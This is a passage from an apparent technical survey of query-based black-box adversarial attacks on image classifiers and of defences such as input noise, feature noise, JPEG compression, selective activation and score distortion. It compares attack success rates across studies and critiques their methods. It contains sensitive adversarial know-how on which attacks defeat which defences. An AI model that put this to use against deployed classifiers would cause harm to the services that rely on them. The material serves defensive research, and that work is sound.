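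This example doesn't show that the attacker is worse off. The noise adds 15 to every input, so the difference between two candidates doesn't change. The other example is a single network unit that returns the larger of zero and a weighted input. Averaging smooths the corner at zero but never reverses the order of two inputs. An average can mislead the attacker only if the noise changes which candidate is better, as it might where the margin curves sharply. Even then, the defended classifier also labels noisy copies, so the averaged score is arguably the right one to attack.

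Qin and colleagues also conclude that averaging has a limited effect. Their upper bound for an attacker who averages has one part that shrinks with the number of repeats and another, proportional to ν⁴d³/μ², that doesn't. But the second part is also proportional to how far the attacker moves the picture after each estimate, so the attacker can reduce it by making smaller moves and more estimates. This again increases the number of queries the attack needs, but doesn't set a limit on the attack.

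### Fixed and shared noise

Averaging only reduces errors that change from one query to the next. If a defence distorts scores by a fixed rule, as the one by Fu and colleagues does, the same picture always gets the same wrong score. If each candidate in the example above had an error that was drawn once and then fixed, the attacker would have a 56% chance of picking the better candidate, however many times they queried each one.

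Fixed errors must still be large to hide large differences. If no score is wrong by more than b, the attacker ranks two candidates correctly whenever their true losses differ by more than 2b. The bound from Berahas and colleagues also holds for any errors up to b, including fixed errors and those chosen to do the most damage, so finite differences give the right sign for any slope steeper than 2√(Lb). Fixed noise therefore limits how small a difference the attacker can detect by repeating queries, whereas independent noise increases the number of queries needed to detect a given difference. An attacker can also learn and exploit a fixed rule.

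Noise is a much weaker defence when several queries share it. If a service uses one noise pattern for a whole batch of pictures, similar pictures get similar errors, which largely cancel when the attacker subtracts one score from another. With a correlation of 0.99 between the two errors in the example, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.071 to 0.007. A single comparison is then right 92% of the time, as often as a comparison averaged over 100 repeats with independent noise.

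*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves bounds on the number of queries an algorithm needs to minimise a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no false minima. To get within a distance a of the minimum value in d dimensions, the algorithm needs on the order of d²/a² queries if every answer has fresh noise, but only about d/a² if each pair of queries shares the same noise. For an input of CIFAR size, the first number is roughly 3,000 times the second, ignoring constants. A defender who relies on noise should therefore draw it afresh for every query.

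### Lower bounds for every attacker

Duchi and colleagues prove bounds that apply to any algorithm that only reads function values. For the hardest convex function with 3,072 inputs, a slope of at most 1 and a search region of radius 1, getting within 0.1 of the minimum takes at least about 147,000 queries when each answer has fresh noise of 0.05. Alabdulkareem and Honorio (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, prove a similar result for estimating a gradient. With d inputs and T noisy answers, the worst-case error of any method is at least a constant times √(d/T). Once a method reaches this limit, guaranteeing half the error takes at least four times as many queries.

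Neither result gives a minimum number of queries for attacks on networks. A network's margin isn't convex, and it may be nothing like the hardest function in the proof. The attacker also doesn't need to find the margin's minimum or estimate its gradient accurately.

Głuch and Urbanke instead bound the success of the attack itself. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the training method, but not the training examples. After querying the classifier for labels, the attacker has to commit to a plan that says how to change every possible input. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. The proof works by counting:

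1. With two labels, q answers can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker chooses from at most 2^q plans.
2. Suppose no single plan succeeds against more than a share s of the classifiers that training could have produced.
3. All the plans together then succeed against a share of at most 2^q × s, so an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

Training methods are safer by this measure if their decision boundaries vary a lot from one training set to another. But the bound is small because it is logarithmic. If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the bound is 20 queries. For a bound of 1,000 queries, s would have to be about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

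Głuch and Urbanke get large lower bounds for two artificial problems. In the first, the data are points on two parallel lines, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. The attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples. If the classifier used a straight boundary on the same data, two binary searches would roughly locate it, however many examples there were. The second problem is to separate two concentric spheres with a small network. They prove a bound proportional to d, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors, and they expect an attack with about d² queries to be possible.

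They also argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears for many training methods when the attacker has a limited number of queries. Their theorem assumes that a newly trained classifier's chance of mislabelling any particular point is at most C times δ, its error rate on ordinary inputs. If an unlimited attacker could raise the error rate to η, a limited one needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. A more accurate classifier therefore gets a stronger guarantee, but with C and η both equal to 1, the guarantee is under 3 queries at 5% error and still only about 28 at an error rate of one in a billion.

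Another of their results concerns a defence that at most doubles the classifier's error on ordinary inputs and guarantees that an attack needs a number of queries proportional to the distance between the classes divided by √d × ε. For CIFAR, √d is about 55. Ignoring constants, a guarantee of 100 queries would therefore require an ε about 5,500 times smaller than the distance between the classes, which is far too small to be useful.

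These bounds also cover strategies meant to work on all inputs, whereas a real attacker usually works on one picture and keeps querying until an attack succeeds. A boundary that takes millions of queries to map could still pass close to that picture in a direction the attacker can find with ten.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* studies how many label queries are needed to establish whether a single input has an adversarial example. Even for straight boundaries in a plane, the answer depends on the norm. With the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the allowed changes form a diamond. Any line that cuts off part of the diamond cuts off a corner, so querying the input and the four corners is enough. With the ℓ2 norm, the allowed changes form a disc, and a line can always cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points, so no finite number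 of queries is enough. The number becomes finite if the tester may be wrong about inputs whose nearest error lies only just outside the disc. But for classifiers that give a different label to just one point in the plane, the number is infinite even with this allowance. A lower bound can therefore be infinite because the error is so well hidden that no attacker would find it either.

A later general bound comes from work on language models. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how much information each answer gives away about something the attacker wants to learn. If the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, each answer leaks at most I bits, and the attacker accepts a probability p of being wrong, then:

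number of queries ≥ [(1 − p) × log₂K − 1] / I

For a secret of 100 bits and p = 10%, the attacker needs at least 89 queries at 1 bit per answer and 9 queries at 10 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler bound, log₂(1/p)/I, which can't be right in general because it would require ten one-bit answers to learn a yes-or-no secret with an error of 0.1%, when one such answer can reveal it with no error. In their experiments on seven language models, attacks took about 1,000 queries when the models returned only text and about 100 when they also returned scores for each word fragment. This is consistent with the advantage that score-based attacks have on images.

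The formula is harder to apply to an image classifier, because the attacker doesn't have to identify a particular secret. A picture may have a huge number of adversarial examples within ε, and any of them will do. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, so no correct lower bound for that network and ε could require more than 11 queries for most pictures. A useful lower bound would have to apply to a defended network and account for how the defence changes the network's answers. None of the theorems above gives such a bound for a network trained on photographs.

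## Experiments that alter the input

Researchers have to measure how many queries an attack on a real, defended network takes, because no theorem predicts it. Defences that alter the picture before classification are the easiest to test, because they work with an existing network. Most of them add Gaussian noise. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in these experiments, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically shifts each value by two or three steps on the usual 255-step scale.

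### Clean accuracy as the noise grows

Adding a little noise to the input reduces accuracy only slightly. The table combines measurements by Byun and colleagues, by Zimmer and colleagues, and by Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), who retested several older noise defences in *Random Logit Scaling*.

| Images and network | Source | No noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
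| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Byun and colleagues | 91.3% | 90.6% | 87.6% | |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 96.2% | 95.1% | 92.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Zimmer and colleagues | 95% | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Byun and colleagues | 76.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% | |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Zimmer and colleagues | 81% | 80% | 80% | 76% |

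Accuracy falls faster as the noise grows. On CIFAR-10, the drop is about one point or less at 0.01, between half a point (VGG-16) and nearly four points (WideResNet-28-10) at 0.02, and 13 points at 0.05. The formula for linear classifiers predicts this pattern, because noise rarely changes a label until its standard deviation is a sizeable fraction of the picture's distance from the decision boundary. Since the drop varies so much between networks, a setting that suits one may be a poor choice for another.

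### How well noise stops attacks

In an early experiment, Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures that the undefended network labelled correctly, with an ℓ2 bound of 5 and 20,000 queries. On average, the attacks succeeded on 87.9% of the pictures without a defence and on 10.0% with noise of 0.01. The noise lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Later tests with the same amount of noise were much less favourable. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Javeri and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on 81% of images within 1,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries on their own ResNet-18 and measured a 90% success rate. Both groups drew 1,000 test images at random.

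Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the distortion bound. For CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 change of 1. The two later studies allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.05, which permits an ℓ2 change of up to 2.8. Javeri and colleagues tried both kinds of bound on one network. Noise cut the success rate of Square Attack from 88% to 25% with the ℓ2 bound of 1, but only from 99% to 81% with the ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. A looser bound lets the attacker take bigger steps, which change the margin by more than the noise does. Noise did not reduce the success rate of BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. The rate was 80% without noise and 83% with it.

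Noise disrupts label-only attacks more because they send most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the label. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 changed the label of 2.1% of ordinary pictures but about 25% of the attackers' queries. At 0.001, the figures were 0.2% and about 22%. This is the best argument for noise as a defence, because the same noise affects attackers far more often than customers.

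How much this helps depends on the query budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, HopSkipJump had these success rates:

| Noise | Clean accuracy | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 91.3% | 48% | 68% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 87.6% | 24% | 27% | 30% |

The weakest noise only delays the attack. It nearly halves the success rate at 2,000 queries, but most of that benefit is gone by 10,000, so a test that stopped at 2,000 would overstate the protection. Noise of 0.01 holds up much better, although HopSkipJump relies on consistent answers and is therefore easy to disrupt with noise.

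Noise of 0.02 gives lower clean accuracy and higher attack success than noise of 0.01. Dashtbani and colleagues also found that raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 helped Bandit, an attack that reuses earlier gradient estimates to save queries. Its success rate rose on all three of their CIFAR-10 networks, for example from 47% to 55% on ResNet-18. On that network, however, the extra noise cut the success rate of Square Attack from 90% to 79%, so the best amount of noise depends on which attack the defender expects.

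Byun and colleagues also tried randomly varying the noise strength from query to query. This raised clean accuracy slightly, but mainly because it reduced the average noise. Varying the strength had almost no benefit once they doubled the maximum to restore the old average. Clean accuracy was then 90.4% instead of 90.6%, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 25% of pictures instead of 23%.

Noise weakens an attack less when the attacker has a substitute model, because the noise does not affect the search directions that the substitute supplies. On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues tested Subspace Attack, which takes its search directions from two substitute networks. It succeeded on every image without a defence and on 61% when noise of 0.01 was added to the input. The success rate with noise was the same at 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so the attack had found nearly all its adversarial examples within the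 first 5,000.

### When more noise lowers both accuracies

Zimmer and colleagues tested stronger noise against PopSkipJump, the label-only attack that tolerates noisy answers. They allowed the attack 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 change of up to 3 on CIFAR-10. Raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.07 lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 65% and robust accuracy from 71% to 60%.

Extra noise can lower robust accuracy because it mislabels pictures even without an attack. They measured robust accuracy on 100 pictures that the undefended classifier gets right. If noise lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 65%, only about 65/95, or 68%, of such pictures keep their correct label before the attacker does anything. Robust accuracy can't be much higher than that. The same division gives a rough split for every noise level:

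| Noise | Clean accuracy | Pictures still correct after noise alone | Robust accuracy | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 99% | 53% | 46 |
| 0.05 | 82% | 86% | 71% | 15 |
| 0.07 | 65% | 68% | 60% | 8 |
| 0.08 | 54% | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 38% | 33% | 5 |

More noise keeps making the attack less effective, but beyond 0.05 it causes more new mistakes than it prevents, so no defender should choose a stronger setting. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with noise of 0.07, which gains 13 points in robust accuracy and loses 30 in clean accuracy. Noise of 0.05 gains 24 points and loses 13, so their example makes a real trade-off look much worse than it has to be.

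### Fine-tuning on noisy pictures

Ordinary training uses only clean pictures. Noise of 0.05 moves a CIFAR picture an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8, because the small changes to its 3,072 colour values add up. The network therefore has to classify pictures unlike any it was trained on, and its decision boundary may lie close to them.

Qin and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning, or training an existing network a little further. They added fresh Gaussian noise to each training picture and kept its correct label. To fit these examples, the network has to give the same label to all the noisy copies of a picture, which pushes the boundary away from the original. By the linear formula, noise of 0.05 has a 16% chance of changing the label of a picture at distance 0.05 from the boundary. If fine-tuning increased that distance to 0.125, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

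They then compared the defences under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 random ImageNet images. For each attack, they chose the step size and number of repeated queries that worked best for the attacker. SignHunter, one of the attacks, estimates only the sign of each gradient component. The last four columns give attack success rates.

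| Images and defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 52% | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning only | 91.7% | 59% | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and noise 0.05 | 92.4% | 48% | 16% | 59% | 62% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.9% | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
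| ImageNet, noise 0.02 | 73.0% | 76% | 46% | 69% | 90% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning only | 74.7% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning and noise 0.05 | 71.2% | 58% | 40% | 65% | 85% |

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network can take two and a half times as much noise while losing about one more point of clean accuracy, and every attack in the table does worse. But even without noise, the fine-tuned network is nearly five points less accurate than the original, so fine-tuning now causes much of the loss that the noise caused before. Fine-tuning also takes 50 passes through the training set.

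The ImageNet results are weaker. Fine-tuning barely reduces clean accuracy there, but Square Attack still succeeds on 85% of images even after the defender loses nearly four points of accuracy. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the highest success rate in each row matters more than the average.

### Noise inside the network

A network processes a picture in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called features, to the next. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to these features instead of to the picture.

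Moving the noise to a deeper layer can help because the same amount of noise affects some pictures more than others. Suppose one picture has a margin of 4 and another has a margin of 1, and noise in the input makes both margins vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first picture is eight standard deviations from a wrong label and the second is two. Now suppose noise in a deeper layer makes the first margin vary with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both pictures are now two standard deviations from a wrong label, so each gets the correct label about 98% of the time. But an attacker working on the first picture faces four times as much noise as before. In VGG19, Nguyen and colleagues found that noise in the deeper layers gave more of this protection than noise in the input for the same loss of clean accuracy.

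The two defences were adjusted to lose similar amounts of clean accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer than one at a fixed noise level. The table gives robust accuracy against Square Attack with 10,000 queries, on 1,000 random images covering every class. DeiT and ViT are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with each other.

| Images and network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Noise in the input: clean / robust | Noise in the features: clean / robust |
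|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 96.3% | 94.9% / 27% | 94.9% / 58% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 97.7% | 96.0% / 49% | 96.0% / 53% |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT | 98.4% | 96.6% / 68% | 96.3% / 68% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.9% | 95.8% / 61% | 96.0% / 63% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 74.2% | 71.4% / 18% | 71.2% / 22% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 80.4% | 78.5% / 40% | 78.4% / 42% |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 82.0% | 79.6% / 66% | 79.8% / 69% |
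| ImageNet, ViT | 79.2% | 77.1% / 61% | 77.2% / 63% |

Apart from VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the gains are between zero and four points. Each robust accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so none of these gains is strong evidence on its own, though noise in the features does better in nearly every case. The choice of network matters more. On ImageNet, the two transformers with noise in the input are between 19 and 26 points more robust than a ResNet50 with noise in either place.

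Dashtbani and colleagues retested feature noise, with mixed results. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reduced clean accuracy slightly less than input noise of 0.01 did and cut the success rate of Square Attack to 71%, compared with 90% for the input noise. On VGG-16, feature noise cut the success rate to 54% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, while input noise of 0.02 cut the success rate to 55% and lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found a large advantage for feature noise on the closely related VGG19, so the benefit seems to depend on details such as the choice of layers and the training of the network.

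Input noise also does better than feature noise against at least one label-only attack. When Nguyen and colleagues ran SignFlip on a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 86% with input noise and 77% with feature noise, at almost the same clean accuracy. Feature noise is a reasonable choice when score-based attacks are the main concern, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

### Random cropping and JPEG compression

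Random cropping cuts out a random part of the picture and enlarges it to the original size. Zimmer and colleagues tested seven crop sizes against PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. In that series, cropping to 29 of the 32 pixels on each side lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 91% and robust accuracy from 41% to 37%. Only a 22-pixel crop gave higher robust accuracy than no defence, at 49%, but it lowered clean accuracy to 67%. Cropping was much more useful on CIFAR-100, where a 27-pixel crop raised robust accuracy from 17% to 46% and lowered clean accuracy from 60% to 50%.

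On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues tested a similar defence that enlarges each picture by a random amount and adds a random border. Attacks succeeded on an average of 22.5% of pictures with this defence and 10.0% with noise of 0.01. Clean accuracy was also about one point higher with the noise.

JPEG compression is the usual way to make picture files smaller. As *MAPE* (2026) explains, it represents a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns and rounds away some of the fine detail, which can remove small adversarial changes. Zimmer and colleagues tested it against SurFree, an attack that relies on consistent answers, because JPEG always gives the same result for the same picture and so the attack would not fail just because of randomness.

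JPEG compression at quality 85, the lightest setting tested, raised robust accuracy from 21% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and from 61% to 78% on ImageNet. It lowered clean accuracy by three points on both datasets. Heavier compression resulted in lower clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at quality 10, for example, clean accuracy was 48% and robust accuracy was 50%.

These gains are large, but SurFree does not account for the compression. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG's robust accuracy falls close to zero against white-box attacks that do. Adversarial examples therefore still exist for the compressed images, and JPEG helps only as long as the attacker fails to find them.

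### Applying the defence only at low confidence

All these defences alter ordinary pictures as much as the attacker's. Zimmer and colleagues try to avoid this with selective activation, which they can combine with any of them. It works as follows:

1. Run the undefended classifier and read its confidence, meaning the score of its top label.
2. If the confidence is at least τ, return that answer.
3. If the confidence is below τ, alter the picture, classify it again and return the new answer.

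With τ = 0 the defence is never active, and with τ = 1 it is active for almost every picture. The classifier must run twice on inputs below the threshold, but it needs no retraining.

Networks are often overconfident, so Zimmer and colleagues first calibrate the scores. They divide the network's raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. If two labels have raw outputs of 4 and 2, the confidence is 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2. Dividing by T never changes which label comes first, so calibration has no effect on the accuracy of the undefended classifier. To choose T, they sort the pictures into groups by confidence and minimise:

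Σ (share of pictures in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 60% of the pictures to which it assigns 60% confidence, so the pictures with confidence below τ include many that it already gets wrong. Changing the labels of these pictures reduces accuracy less than changing those of high-confidence pictures, because fewer of the labels are correct. Calibration isn't essential to the defence, since a different T mainly changes which value of τ works best.

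Two propositions support the method. One is that ordinary pictures tend to get high confidence. Training minimises −log(p), where p is the score of the correct label. This penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.11 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1, so training keeps pushing p upwards. High confidence on training pictures does not guarantee high confidence on new ones, but Zimmer and colleagues also checked the test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, 90% of them had a confidence above 90%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, only about 80% had a confidence above 50%, so a high threshold affects many more ordinary pictures on those datasets.

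The other proposition is that a label-only attacker must enter the low-confidence region. The proof uses the line between the original picture and a wrongly labelled one. The top two labels tie where this line crosses the decision boundary, so neither can score above one half there.

Zimmer and colleagues state that confidence is limited throughout the binary search, but their proof establishes this only at the boundary. Suppose confidence reaches 80% at 3.5% of the line's length on either side of the boundary. The first query of a binary search can be up to 50% of the length from the boundary, and the next four up to 25%, 12.5%, 6.3% and 3.1%. With τ = 0.8, the first four queries may get undefended answers, and the defence is certain to be active only from the fifth onwards. The attacker can still find the boundary roughly, though not precisely.

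The proposition also doesn't rule out high-confidence adversarial examples. If a picture within ε gets a wrong label with confidence above τ, the defence never alters it. A score-based attacker can see the confidence and might jump across the low-confidence region in one large step. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding this region is harder without scores, and all the attacks in their experiments are label-only.

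### Testing selective activation

With noise of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, Zimmer and colleagues obtained these results against PopSkipJump:

| Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 95% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 54% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 (always on) | 82% | 71% |

Compared with always-on noise, a threshold of τ = 0.8 raises clean accuracy from 82% to 94% but lowers robust accuracy from 71% to 59%.

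It is less certain whether this is a better trade-off. Zimmer and colleagues compare the result at τ = 0.8 with always-on noise of 0.07, and report a gain of 29 points in clean accuracy and a loss of one point in robust accuracy. But always-on noise of 0.05 has higher clean and robust accuracy than 0.07, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit. Their CIFAR-100 example has the same problem. Selective noise gains 16 points of clean accuracy over a setting with 37% on both measures, but always-on noise of 0.05 gives 46% on both.

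A fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 is with always-on noise of 0.02, which has the same clean accuracy of 94% and a robust accuracy of 53%. Selective activation is six points better, at 59%. Each figure comes from 100 pictures, so its 95% margin of error is about ten points. The margin for the difference is about 14 points if the two samples are independent. The thresholds on either side of 0.8 gave 47% and 54%, which also suggests that the 59% was partly luck.

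Picking the best of many settings can also overstate robust accuracy. Nearly 40 of the selective noise settings kept clean accuracy at 94% or above. Their robust accuracy averaged about 50%, and the best reached 62%. If all of them had a true robust accuracy of 50% and the measurements were independent, the best would still come out at about 61% by chance. The settings with noise of 0.02 and thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 do look better than chance, with an average robust accuracy of 57%, compared with 47% without a defence. But always-on noise of the same strength gave 53% with no further loss of clean accuracy, so most of that gain comes from the noise rather than the threshold.

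Random cropping on CIFAR-100 supports selective defence more consistently. The lightest always-on crop had 53% clean and 35% robust accuracy. Several selective settings beat it on both, including one with 56% clean and 42% robust accuracy. Selective use has more clean accuracy to recover here because cropping reduces it more than light noise does.

The biggest improvements came from JPEG against SurFree. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.97 beat always-on compression at every quality setting:

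| JPEG quality | Always on: clean / robust | τ = 0.99: clean / robust | τ = 0.97: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 92% / 73% | 92% / 65% | 92% / 83% |
| 75 | 90% / 67% | 90% / 71% | 91% / 84% |
| 60 | 87% / 60% | 87% / 60% | 90% / 77% |
| 50 | 85% / 64% | 85% / 60% | 88% / 75% |
| 35 | 80% / 63% | 80% / 57% | 86% / 75% |
| 25 | 75% / 59% | 75% / 59% | 84% / 74% |
| 10 | 48% / 50% | 48% / 49% | 73% / 71% |

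The choice of images alone is unlikely to explain an average gain of 15 points across seven settings. However, the gain disappears at τ = 0.99, and robust accuracy at τ = 0.9 averages only 49%. This is odd, because the theory gives no reason to expect a sharp peak at 0.97.

Other results indicate that SurFree's success varies a lot from run to run. At τ = 0.3, a ten-class classifier should almost never activate the defence, because its confidence is usually near one half even at a boundary between two labels. Robust accuracy should therefore have stayed close to the undefended 21%, but it ranged from 17% to 42% across the seven quality settings. On CIFAR-100 at quality 85, robust accuracy was 85% at τ = 0.97, 49% at 0.99 and 85% again with the defence always on. The reported gain of 34 points on CIFAR-10 "at no decrease" in clean accuracy compares an undefended 21% with 55% at one selective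 setting. Some of that gain may come from the same variation, and repeated runs on more pictures would show how much.

On ImageNet, Zimmer and colleagues allowed the attacker 40,000 queries and an ℓ2 change of up to 21. With JPEG compression, the best selective setting had 80% clean and 82% robust accuracy, against 78% on both for the best always-on setting. The difference is promising but small. The ImageNet test of noise is uninformative because PopSkipJump failed on 97% of pictures without any defence, so a defence could protect at most three more pictures out of 100. Adding noise only lowered robust accuracy, to 79% at a strength of 0.1, mostly because it made the classifier mislabel more pictures even without an attack.

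The undefended robust accuracy of 97% is suspiciously high. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump reduced the median ImageNet distortion to 0.84 within 20,000 queries. PopSkipJump needs about as many queries when the model's answers don't vary, so it should easily have met a bound of 21. SurFree also did worse than in its original tests, where it succeeded on 73% of ImageNet pictures within 2,000 queries and a bound of 10. Here it succeeded on 39% with 20 times as many queries and twice the bound. On CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump succeeded on 53% of undefended pictures, while HopSkipJump reached 89% in the experiments by Byun and colleagues with half the queries and a third of the distortion. The networks differ, but gaps this large suggest that the attacks were much weaker than usual. If so, a stronger attacker could lower all these robust accuracies, perhaps by different amounts for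 the selective and always-on versions.

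## Experiments that alter the returned scores

A defender can leave the input image unchanged and alter only the returned scores. This usually preserves clean accuracy, but it can only make adversarial examples harder to find, not remove them.

Many of them work on the margin between the network's top two raw outputs. If only two labels matter and their raw outputs differ by M, the top label's probability is 1/(1 + e^−M). A margin of 4.5 gives 99%, and a margin of 0.45 gives 61%. An attacker who receives only probabilities can recover the margin from them.

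### Random scores

The simplest approach is to add noise to the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analyses adding small Gaussian noise to every answer. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add larger noise, but only when the top probability is below a threshold τ. The defence then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each label's probability and returns the label with the highest noisy probability.

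Adding noise to the returned probabilities can change the label. If the top two probabilities are 40% and 35%, the noise reverses their order 36% of the time. The effect is much bigger with 1,000 labels, because the largest of 1,000 noise values is typically about 32 percentage points. If the top label has a probability of 28%, some label with a true probability near zero will overtake it about two times in three.

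Aithal and Li calculate that this does little harm on ImageNet, because a picture whose correct label scores below 0.32 is almost always misclassified anyway. Their calculation is inconsistent, because for a correct label at 0.3 they assume both that every other label scores below 0.001 and that the largest of these scores is about 0.35. In their measurements, a threshold of 0.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and thresholds above 0.6 lowered it by nearly 5 points. On CIFAR-10, the loss was close to zero for their better network.

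Because labels can change, this defence also disrupts label-only attacks. On 100 ImageNet pictures with τ = 0.3, the success rate of targeted HopSkipJump fell from 100% to zero, and four targeted score-based attacks succeeded on 8% or less. At the same threshold, untargeted Square Attack succeeded on 38% of pictures, and untargeted SimBA, which tries one small preset pattern at a time, succeeded on 96%. This is probably because an untargeted attacker only has to change the label, and at the point where it changes, the old and new labels can each have a probability of nearly one half. That is well above 0.3, so the defence may never add noise. Raising τ to 0.4 cut SimBA's success rate to zero but Square Attack's only to 30%.

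Random Logit Scaling, the defence proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the raw outputs by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. This never changes which label comes first. For any two labels, it raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power m:

new ratio = (true ratio)^m

Suppose there are two labels, and the attacker has changed a picture so that the correct label's probability falls from 80% to 70%. The table shows the margin between the two probabilities the service would return for each version of the picture.

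| m | Before the change (80% and 20%) | After the change (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 1 (true scores) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If m is 0.5 for the first query and 2 for the second, the margin seems to rise from 0.33 to 0.69, so the attacker rejects a useful change. When m is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, this happens 29% of the time. For a smaller improvement, from 80% to 79%, the comparison is wrong 48% of the time.

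These percentages understate the effect on random search, because the attacker compares each new picture with the lowest margin returned so far. Among 100 queries, the smallest m is typically about 0.6. If the 80% picture drew an m of 0.6, the 70% picture beats it only by drawing an m below 0.98, which has a 5% chance. A single unusually low m can therefore stall the search for a long time.

### Misleading curves

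Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, use a fixed rule instead of random numbers. Their defence, AAA, divides the margin in raw outputs into bands, normally 6 wide. The linear version reflects the margin about the middle of its band:

returned margin = 2 × middle of the band − true margin

The Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues also uses bands, but switches between two rules within each one. If b is the bottom of the band and w its width, the default rules are:

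- upper branch: b + 0.3w + 0.7 × (true margin − b)
- lower branch: b + 0.3w − 0.3 × (true margin − b)

The band consists of narrow strips, each 0.12 wide when w is 6, that alternate between the upper and lower branches. The table shows the results of applying each rule to some margins in the lowest band.

| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 5.02 |
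| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 4.88 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.64 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.30 | 1.53 |

With linear AAA, as an attacker lowers the true margin, the returned margin rises within each band and falls only when the picture crosses into the next band. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9 sees the returned margin fall from 11.9 to 0.1 and accepts the change. Lowering the true margin further then makes the returned margin rise, so an ordinary search can escape only with a single step that takes the true margin from 5.9 to below zero.

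An attacker who notices the sudden drops can infer the rule and search in the opposite direction. The sine version replaces the jagged line with a smooth wave. In the lowest band, the returned margin rises as the true margin falls from about 4.3 to 1.7, but elsewhere it falls with the true margin, so an attacker can't keep reducing the true margin by only raising or only lowering the returned one.

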